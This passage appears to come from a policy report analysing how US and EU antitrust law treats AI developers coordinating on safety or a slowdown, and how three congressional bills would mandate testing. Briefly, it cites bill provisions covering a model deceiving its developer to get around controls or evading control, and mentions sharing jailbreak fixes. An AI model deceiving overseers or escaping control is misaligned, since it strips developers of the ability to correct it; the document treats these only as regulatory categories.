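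An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if they make it in public. Passengers accused four US airlines of agreeing to limit seats to keep fares high, relying partly on executives' public remarks about "capacity discipline". A judge let the case go ahead in 2016, and two of the airlines later settled for a total of $60 million.

The main question in *Buist* is whether any of the companies gave up its freedom to set its own pace. "Dario is right" could easily be an opinion about policy, and sharing an opinion isn't a promise to act on it. Altman's commitment to a first step is closer to an acceptance. The weeks of joint work matter most, but whether they were legal depends on what the companies discussed. Engineers from three companies can compare ways to contain a model without restraining trade, but an agreement among executives to limit the size of the next training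 run would probably be illegal.

The FTC can treat an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had described on a public investor call how the company would end a price war if its competitor cooperated. Only the FTC can bring such a case, so the subscribers can't sue under this rule.

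If the subscribers prove an agreement, the court will have to decide whether it was unreasonable. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by weighing the harms and benefits to competition. The subscribers compare a slowdown to an agreement to limit output and quality, which courts have long treated harshly.

A safety motive may not help the companies much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineering association had banned its members from competing on price because it feared that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because a company can't defend itself by claiming that competition is bad for the public. The July statement comes close to the same argument, since it says competitive pressure makes it hard to slow down. The companies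 could answer that a shared safety standard improves what customers buy, because a safer model is a better product. This works for flaws that harm subscribers, but less well for flaws that harm people who never bought the model, such as one that helps somebody attack a hospital.

In an earlier antitrust case, filed in 1969, the US government accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge. They had allegedly held back a technology that would have protected the public, whereas the AI companies say a slowdown would protect it. But both cases raise the question of whether competitors may jointly decide how fast a technology improves.

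### Exchanging plans without promising anything

Competitors can also break Section 1 by exchanging information, even if they never agree on a price or a date, because the exchange is itself an agreement and can reduce competition.

Suppose two developers are each ready to spend an extra $30 million to finish a model in March instead of June, because each fears that the other will finish first. They show each other their schedules and see that both could finish in June. Each can now save the $30 million, and customers wait three months longer.

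Courts usually judge these exchanges under the rule of reason, asking how many competitors the market has and what kind of information the companies shared. In 1921 the Supreme Court condemned hardwood producers who exchanged detailed reports on sales and expected production. Four years later it allowed makers of maple flooring to share average costs and past sales without identifying any company's figures. The rule also covers exchanges of information other than product prices. In 2001 an appeals court let oil company employees sue over the exchange of salary data.

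A few large developers sell the most capable AI models, so this market is the kind in which courts worry most about exchanges. By the standards in these cases, the risks would be roughly as follows:

| What developers tell each other | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new jailbreak and how to block it | Low | It helps protect products and reveals no commercial plan |
| A method of testing for biological risks | Low | Each developer can still decide when to release a model |
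| Total computing power used last year by ten unnamed developers | Low | The figure is old and hides each company's share |
| How much computing power each will spend on safety next year | Medium | It has a safety purpose but reveals future plans |
| When each will start training or release its next model | High | It tells competitors how hard they need to compete |

A developer can reduce the risk by giving sensitive figures to an independent body that publishes only totals. But with just four companies, each can subtract its own figure from the total and make a good guess at the others' figures.

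### Three kinds of protection

The law can change when information goes to a government. Three doctrines matter:

- *Noerr-Pennington*, which takes its name from Supreme Court cases of 1961 and 1965, protects companies that try to persuade the government to do something. Competitors may lobby together, even for a law that would hurt another company.
- Implied immunity applies when Congress has put an industry under a federal regulator and antitrust law would seriously interfere with that regulation.
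- State-action immunity protects conduct that one of the US states has chosen in place of competition. Despite its name, it doesn't cover the federal government.

### When each developer reports alone

A developer that sends its own report to a regulator hasn't agreed on anything with a competitor, so Section 1 doesn't apply and the developer needs none of the three protections. Such reports include responses to the 2024 federal survey, California's confidential filings and the EU's notifications.

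*Noerr-Pennington* may not cover routine filings. In 1983 an appeals court held that AT&T couldn't avoid antitrust law just by filing its business terms with the Federal Communications Commission. AT&T had chosen the terms itself and wasn't asking officials for anything. The doctrine gives stronger protection to a company that wants officials to act, so it would probably cover Amazon's approach to officials about Fable 5. A company loses the protection if it uses the government's process only to harass a competitor and doesn't care about the result. The law is less settled when a company deliberately gives officials false information.

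Developers can also lobby together for a slowdown. The July statement asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, and the subscribers don't object to such requests. But the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine protects only the request. If developers ask for a law that would delay their models by six months and then agree to the same delay while they wait, the doctrine doesn't protect the delay. A court can also use protected lobbying as evidence of what the companies intended.

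### When an official passes on competitors' plans

Suppose an official tells OpenAI that Anthropic won't release its next model until June, and OpenAI decides to take more time over its own. OpenAI probably hasn't broken Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because it changed its plans by itself, and the federal government can't be sued under the Act. Customers could lose as much as if the two companies had exchanged schedules, even though probably nobody would have broken antitrust law. Confidentiality rules that stop officials from passing on companies' plans are therefore more useful here than antitrust law.

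The companies would face more legal risk if they gave officials their schedules on the understanding that each would learn the others'. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight and asking for the same restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors acted alike, and the Supreme Court found that they had agreed with each other even without direct contact. An official who relays schedules between developers could connect them in the same way.

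The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine wouldn't protect companies that used an official as a messenger, because they wouldn't be asking for any government action. Implied immunity would require a federal statute that put this exchange under a regulator's control, and the June 2026 order on early access isn't a statute. New York's law wouldn't provide state-action immunity, because it doesn't express a state policy of letting developers coordinate.

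An official can tell companies some things without revealing schedules. For example, an agency could confirm that every developer had met a published security standard. This would reassure a company worried about being the only one to spend money on security, but the company would learn nothing about a competitor's next product.

### When officials bring competitors together

An official's invitation doesn't make an illegal agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought surplus petrol to keep prices up, and argued that federal officials knew about it. The Supreme Court held that officials couldn't grant immunity by tacitly approving the scheme, because Congress hadn't given them that power.

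Developers may argue for a slowdown at a government meeting, because the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine protects what they say to officials. If they then agree on release dates among themselves, the doctrine does not protect that agreement, which goes beyond persuading officials.

Implied immunity is also unlikely. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused banks of jointly imposing unfair conditions on buyers of newly issued shares. The Supreme Court blocked the case because the Securities and Exchange Commission had legal authority over such sales, actively used it, and might have given banks instructions that conflicted with an antitrust court's. No federal agency has similar authority over when developers release AI models. *National Gerimedical* (1981) is a closer precedent. In that case, a health insurer refused to work with a hospital that had ignored a local planning body's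 advice, and the Court found no immunity because no regulator had ordered or approved the refusal.

To protect a joint delay, a state would have to say clearly that it wanted to replace competition, and then actively supervise what the companies did. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), the Court refused to protect insurers that had set prices together, because state officials could reject the prices but had done little to check them. California's AI law contains no policy of replacing competition, so an official there couldn't safely organise a joint delay under it.

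The White House accord of 29 September shows which agreements between competitors may be lawful. All four companies in *Buist* signed it, 11 days after the subscribers sued, and in December they agreed on common dates for hiring auditors. These commitments carry little antitrust risk because an audit doesn't stop any company from releasing a better model. A promise to wait until every auditor had finished would carry much more, because it would hold every company to the pace of the slowest.

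Congress has created one way to hold such talks legally. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government arrange "voluntary agreements" between companies to deal with a threat to national defence. The attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement wouldn't achieve the same purpose. Officials supervise the talks, and companies that keep to the approved terms have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Applying it to an AI slowdown would be new and would require an administration that wanted a slowdown.

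### When a law orders the delay

If Congress ordered every developer to wait 30 days before release, the developers would have no agreement to defend because each would be obeying the law. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that the city's rent limits amounted to price-fixing. The Supreme Court disagreed because the city had imposed the limits by itself, and landlords didn't conspire by charging the legal maximum.

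Whether developers were protected from antitrust claims would depend on how the law was written. A law that told developers to agree on a safe pace among themselves would leave the decision to competitors, so Congress would need to include an antitrust exemption if it wanted to protect them. If a state passed such a law, its officials would have to supervise what the developers agreed. If a law ordered a 30-day delay and developers agreed to make it 60, the extra 30 days would not be protected.

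A mandatory delay may still harm competition. But legislators would have made that decision in public, and voters could hold them responsible.

### The European rules

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, specifically including agreements that limit technical development. A concerted practice does not require an agreement. Competitors may break the law if they knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, and the EU's top court has held that a single meeting can be enough.

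Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, officials can presume that a company that privately receives a competitor's future plans and stays silent has accepted and used the information. The company can protect itself by replying that it doesn't want such information or by reporting the disclosure. The guidelines list a product's future features, where customers care about them, among the most sensitive information. A genuine public announcement is usually safer, so Amodei's essay would be less of a problem than a private message with the same content.

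The closest European precedent also involves cars. In 2021 the Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total and spared Daimler, which had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel only for restricting technical development. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a common design for the filler opening on the cleaning-fluid tank. AI developers could similarly agree on a common test format, but not on a promise to do no more than the law requires.

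Companies have a defence if a state forced them to act. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the EU's top court held that Article 101 doesn't apply when national law requires the conduct or leaves no room for competition. State encouragement isn't a defence, though it can reduce the fine. The defence therefore covers a developer that obeys a compulsory EU delay, but not one that joins a delay because a Commission official suggested it. As in the United States, a developer that only sends the AI Office a report on its own model has no agreement with a competitor.

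A company can also argue under Article 101's exception that a joint safety measure does more good than harm. It would have to show that customers get a fair share of the benefits, that the restriction is necessary and that enough competition remains. A shared security standard could plausibly pass this test, but a general slowdown would be hard to justify because customers would get a less capable model in return for a benefit that is hard to measure.

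### Amodei's waiver and Altman's reply

Amodei wrote in his essay that it would help if the US government mediated safety talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them. Officials wouldn't have to attend, but they would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

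Altman is right that much of the work can start now, because developers can already improve their own safeguards and share information about jailbreaks. But the joint limit on progress that Amodei's essay proposed would be legally dangerous without an exemption, so he is right to ask for one. Their public statements don't establish how much protection the industry wants. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad one that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

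The administration's phrase "moat-digging" suggests that established companies would use an exemption to keep others out. A slowdown by the leaders alone would make it easier for others to compete. The criticism is stronger if the leaders could also write standards that newcomers had to meet. An exemption that covered only the leaders' own conduct would avoid much of this danger.

Other responses were also hostile. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, according to Huamani. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman and a vice chair of the SI Force, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to limit development together (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI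 Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks without an exemption. But an exemption has some support in Congress, where senators tried to add one for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

The companies' motives matter less than what an exemption would allow, because a developer could sincerely fear its own models and still profit if its competitors slowed down too.

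### Guidance or an exemption

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most members of a November panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but wanted guidance from the agencies that enforce it. One said industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another feared that technology would soon make rules passed by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can change their guidance more easily. The same expert cited the *Professional Engineers* case and warned against asking competition officials to weigh safety against lost competition, which they have no expertise in doing. At least one panelist was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

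A company that wants to know whether a plan is legal can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended these, and one wanted the agencies to answer promptly. The agencies could also publish general advice, as they did in 2014 with a joint statement that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar statement on jailbreaks and methods for containing models would be easy to justify, because the information is just as technical.

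The agencies last issued general guidance on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew it in December 2024. They were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Guidance wouldn't have prevented *Buist*, though. In a business review letter, the Justice Department states what it currently intends to do, but subscribers or a state's attorney general can still sue. A judge might find the department's reasoning persuasive but wouldn't have to follow it. A developer that has followed official advice could therefore still face years of litigation and triple damages, which is the best argument for some action by Congress.

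Congress could reduce that risk without a broad exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). A 1984 law supports this view. Companies that register a joint research project with the government face only single damages if a court later finds the project illegal, and courts must judge it under the rule of reason. Congress could offer the same terms to developers that register their safety talks, but exclude discussion of prices, training schedules or release dates. Companies could then compare safeguards at much lower risk, but a joint slowdown would still need a separate law.

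## The bills in Congress that would make disclosure compulsory

Three bills in Congress would make outside testing of frontier models compulsory and let the government block dangerous ones, instead of leaving officials and developers to negotiate case by case as they did in 2026. Developers could no longer legally refuse a request like the one OpenAI received in June, but they could learn the rules in advance. The effect on new developers would depend mainly on who does the testing, how long it takes and how large a company must be for the law to apply.

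### Where the bills stand

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service, which carries congressional press releases. The day before, three members of the House published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft to get comments before formally introducing it. The third bill is a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it in September as pending in committee. Obernolte, a Republican, hasn't put his name to the revision, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

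Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three for the newsletter Transformer:

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | Private verifiers |
| Main condition | The government must approve a model before release | Models must meet federal safety standards, with tests before internal or external use | No binding federal safety standards |

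All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block a dangerous model, and would leave stronger state laws in force. Earlier drafts would not have left those laws in force. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act. The July draft would still have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models.

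Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in the next one, which Democrats will control. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were also reported in September to be working on a bill, but Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, thought in October that it was a long way from a deal. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory testing in 2025, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported.

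### What developers would have to reveal

The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Its embedded evaluators would learn much more than the frameworks and reports contain. They would test a model before the developer's own staff started using it, whereas the June 2026 order provides for access only in the last weeks before release. Earlier testing would close much of the order's gap in covering internal use, but it would also bring officials into close contact with projects the company hadn't announced.

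The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives the clearest definition of an incident. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, under the same conditions as in California's law.

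California requires actual harm in its other three categories. According to its summary, the July bill requires harm only for the second, so a developer would have to report stolen weights even if the thief hadn't used them. The attack on Hugging Face would also fit the July bill more easily, as a loss of control.

These terms still need precise definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report. A large developer can ask its lawyers about every doubtful case, while a small one may report too much or miss a required report.

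The SAFE AI Act would also go beyond disclosure by letting CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, require developers to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources they use to develop them. Officials could enforce these limits only if they knew each developer's training plans, which are among its most valuable secrets.

The effect on competition would depend on the form of the limit. Suppose CAISI let every developer triple its training computing power each year. A leader with 10 units would have 30 after a year. A newcomer with one unit would have three, even if investors had given it enough money for 20, and it would stay at a tenth of the leader's size for as long as the limit lasted. A ceiling on total computing power would instead hold back the leader while the newcomer caught up. The draft mentions both growth in capabilities and inputs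 to development, so much would depend on how CAISI used the power.

### Deadlines, orders and appeals

An approval requirement without a deadline can delay a model indefinitely. If Congress sets a deadline, it also has to decide what happens when officials miss it. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a blueprint for federal regulation that would require CAISI to test each model but give it no power to block one. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model anyway. As the institute says, such a requirement has force only if CAISI can keep up with every release. But the rule also guarantees developers a launch date. A reasonable compromise would let the release go ahead after the deadline unless officials had identified a specific danger in writing.

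CAISI could not currently handle the work these bills would give it. *Check Before Launch*, a paper by the think tank Third Way that argues for compulsory testing, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls it too small for systematic work. Of the bills, the SAFE AI Act would strain that budget most. If CAISI placed five evaluators at each of ten developers and paid each evaluator $300,000 a year (invented figures), their pay alone would use up the $15 million.

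Too few staff would also create a queue. Suppose CAISI had two review teams, each review took four weeks, and six developers finished a model in the same month. The first two developers would wait four weeks and the last two would wait 12, nearly half of a six-month lead. The order of the queue could therefore decide which company led the market, so officials would need a fixed rule for setting it.

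The bills' start dates also differ. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules, including those on safety frameworks and on licensing private verifiers. If Congress passed both bills on 1 March 2027, the FRONTIER Act's rules would be due on 28 August that year, while most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start in September 2028.

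The shorter deadline may not be realistic. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis of the July bill, points out that the bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions, and that office would have to hire people before it could write all these rules. Hashim and colleagues consider 18 months a very long wait at the current pace of AI, and they are right as far as safety is concerned. Small developers would benefit from the time to prepare. But during those 18 months the commerce secretary could use the emergency power to stop a model before developers had federal standards to follow, which would repeat the main problem of June 2026.

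A binding order at least gives a developer a decision it can challenge. SAFE's sponsors promise due process, and federal law generally lets companies ask a court to review an agency's final decisions. The speed of that review matters as much as the right to it, because a model could lose much of its lead before a court overturned a mistaken order. A developer with other products could survive the delay, but a company with one model might have to accept whatever terms officials offered.

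### Whether approval would protect incumbents

The law professor Daniel Lyons argued in May 2026 that requiring approval would favour established firms and that officials can't certify that a model is safe. A bill could address one of these objections without addressing the other.

Evidence from other regimes on competition is mixed. More companies entered the market for some medical devices after American officials began reviewing them less strictly. But China has accepted well over a thousand AI services under a rule that works like a licence. An approval requirement makes entering a market more expensive, but it doesn't have to limit the market to a few firms if officials decide quickly and apply known criteria.

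Lyons's argument about safety is stronger. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts to misuse a model and all of them fail, the testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of similar attempts would succeed. If users made a million such attempts, up to 3,000 could still work. This estimate also assumes that attackers would try the same sorts of things as the testers, when they have every reason to try something else.

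But a regulator can reject a model that clearly fails without promising that every other model is safe, just as a driving examiner can fail someone for running a red light without guaranteeing that everyone who passes will avoid accidents. The objection therefore counts most against the MONITOR Act, which would hold back every covered model until officials approved it, and less against a power to stop a model when there is evidence of a particular danger.

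Approval could also make customers too confident in a model, or give its developer an excuse when something goes wrong. The SAFE AI Act partly deals with the second problem by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. But liability also affects competition, because a large company can pay a $200 million claim, while a start-up may have to buy expensive insurance or leave a victim unpaid.

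Supporters of legislation reply that the government already approves models informally, and more arbitrarily than it would under a law. The Center for American Progress cites the release of GPT-5.6, and Third Way calls the current system "ad hoc governance" by executive orders and export controls. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise this system.

This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that the alternative to a licensing law is a free market, but it has two weaknesses. First, informal pressure has so far affected only a few of the most capable models, whereas a law might cover more models and would be hard to repeal. Second, a law would replace informal control only if Congress also stopped officials from using other powers against a model that had already passed. Otherwise, a developer could get approval under the MONITOR Act and then receive an export-control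 letter like the one Anthropic received for Fable 5.

If approval mainly protected incumbents, one would also expect them to ask for it, but Anthropic has asked for something much narrower. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays an account of a draft bill that the company gave to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

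Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. So at least one leading developer seems to see a government veto as a threat to its business rather than protection from competitors. The draft may still favor Anthropic. It would override some state laws and require periodic evaluations, which Anthropic can pay for more easily than a newcomer can.

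### Thresholds

The simplest way to protect new developers is to exempt them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed high thresholds based on both spending and revenue. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have moved in the same direction. Their June draft had a revenue floor of $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and another threshold at $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that by July the bill sorted developers into three tiers based on computing power, revenue and development spending, with different duties for each tier.

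Revenue and spending catch different companies. In the table below, both thresholds are $500 million a year and all the companies are invented:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Covered by revenue test? | Covered by spending test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | $20 billion | $10 billion | Yes | Yes |
| New laboratory with rich investors | 0 | $1 billion | No | Yes |
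| Small open-weight developer | $5 million | $80 million | No | No |
| Retailer training one model | $300 billion | $120 million | Yes | No |

A revenue test alone would exempt the new laboratory, even though it could build a model as dangerous as the established company's. A spending test alone would cover the laboratory before it had sold anything. If the law covered only developers that met both tests, only the established company in this example would be covered, which is the best outcome for market entry and the worst for safety. Congress could use spending to decide who must allow testing, since spending is a better guide than revenue to what a model might be able to do, and use revenue to decide who pays for the testing. The new laboratory would then have to allow testing but wouldn't have to pay for it until it had customers.

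Critics say thresholds protect small firms only until those firms succeed. A company with $60 million in revenue that triples every year, for example, will pass $500 million in just under two years, perhaps after releasing only two or three models. It will then face its first full review at about the time it starts to take customers from the leaders, which will have been through the process many times.

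A threshold may also encourage the company to sell itself. If it had to spend $10 million a year on its own compliance department, while an incumbent could add its models to an existing department for $2 million, the company would be worth more to the incumbent than to its own shareholders. A law meant to spare small developers could therefore reduce the number of independent ones.

Neither problem justifies dropping the threshold, because a firm can pay for compliance much more easily at $500 million in revenue than at $5 million. Lawmakers could instead soften the transition by giving a company a year's notice after it crosses the threshold, phasing in the duties, and letting smaller firms volunteer for a review early so that their first one doesn't come at the worst moment. Tiers like those in the July bill do some of this, provided the steps between them are small.

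The main duties in the California and New York laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which limits how much the state laws would add to a newcomer's burden. Duplicate paperwork would fall mostly on the largest companies and on those that had just passed the threshold.

### Private certifiers

MONITOR and FRONTIER would both rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess a developer's models or safety practices. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the new office in the Commerce Department would license and oversee these organisations. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the June draft, explains how that version would have worked. CAISI would decide what level of risk was acceptable, after consulting security agencies and outside experts. Verifiers would monitor the developer continuously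 and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If they found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could take the matter to court.

This arrangement has advantages for a new developer. Private firms can hire faster and pay more than a government agency, so the queue should be shorter. If one verifier is slow, the developer can go to another. And if a judge has to order the block, an official who dislikes a company can't remove its product alone.

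Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", as quoted by Capitol Releases, but there may be too few developers to support one. If a law covered ten developers and five verifiers shared the work equally, each verifier would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. That would make it hard for a verifier to tell a client that its model wasn't ready.

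How evaluators are paid affects their independence. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Developers couldn't pay for a particular result, but they could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could shop around for better ratings. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included a yearly check on auditors' independence, which would help. It would be safer still for the regulator to assign a verifier to each developer and pay the verifier from an industry-wide fee.

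Competition between verifiers could also lower standards if each verifier chose its own tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate in September that the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards and that independent audits should be mandatory. The revised FRONTIER Act would satisfy at most the second demand, because it has no binding federal standards. Without them, verifiers would have nothing fixed to certify against, and customers would find it hard to compare their certificates.

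Private verification also changes who might leak a secret. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the government, so the criminal penalties in the Trade Secrets Act would cover them. Those penalties don't generally cover a private verifier's employees. Contracts and ordinary trade-secret law would, but a start-up might not be able to afford a lawsuit. Congress could extend the penalties to verifiers by adding one sentence to the law. It could also bar anyone who had tested a developer's models from working for a competitor for a year afterward, a rule that would be useful for government evaluators as well.

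Verifiers can only judge what a developer shows them. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Without such reports, a company that hid its worst test results could get the same certificate as an honest competitor. A small government team that repeated a random sample of the verifiers' tests would catch some of this. Third Way similarly says that either kind of testing depends on a properly funded CAISI.

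### One entrant and one incumbent

Two hypothetical developers can illustrate how the designs differ. Each finishes a frontier model on the same day, and every bill covers both. The entrant has 100 employees, spends $15 million a month and has no other products to sell. The incumbent has 5,000 technical employees, earns money from older models and expects the new one to add $2 million a day in profit. The example assumes a 60-day review because the real length would depend on staffing and on rules that officials haven't written.

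Under the MONITOR Act, the entrant hires a verifier, waits for approval, and spends $30 million before its first sale. The incumbent loses $120 million in delayed profit, but this doesn't threaten its business, whereas the entrant has to persuade investors to fund two extra months. Because approval comes before release, the incumbent's staff could probably also use the new model while they waited.

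The SAFE AI Act would take away that last advantage by requiring tests before internal use. If the model made technical staff 10% more productive, and each employee cost $500,000 a year, a 60-day wait would cost the incumbent about another $41 million and the entrant less than $1 million. Of the three bills, SAFE would therefore do most to reduce the incumbent's head start during a review. But the incumbent's review might finish sooner, because evaluators who knew its systems would already be in its offices, while the entrant would be explaining its work to a new team.

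The FRONTIER Act would probably cause the least delay. If verification continued throughout the year, as the June draft proposed, neither company would have to wait for it before launching, though officials could still block a model if they found a reason to. The entrant's main burden would be the verifier's fee, which at an assumed $3 million a year would be less than 2% of its spending.

| Bill | Entrant's loss in this example | Incumbent's loss in this example | Main new risk of a leak |
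|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | $30 million, before any sales | $120 million | The verifier, which may also work for a competitor |
| SAFE | About $31 million | About $161 million | Officials with long access to unreleased models |
| FRONTIER | $3 million a year in fees | A similar or larger fee | The verifier |

The figures do not include the cost of uncertainty, which could be the entrant's largest. Investors can plan for a review that always takes 60 days, but an entrant will find it harder to raise money if the review could take anywhere from 20 to 180 days, even if the average is still 60.

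The comparison changes if the entrant wants to publish its model's weights. Officials can't recall published weights with an emergency order, so they would have good reason to review an open-weight model more carefully before release. That would lengthen the wait for developers that often have little revenue. Meanwhile, a developer in China could publish a similar model. Congress could restrict American companies' use of that model but couldn't delay its release.
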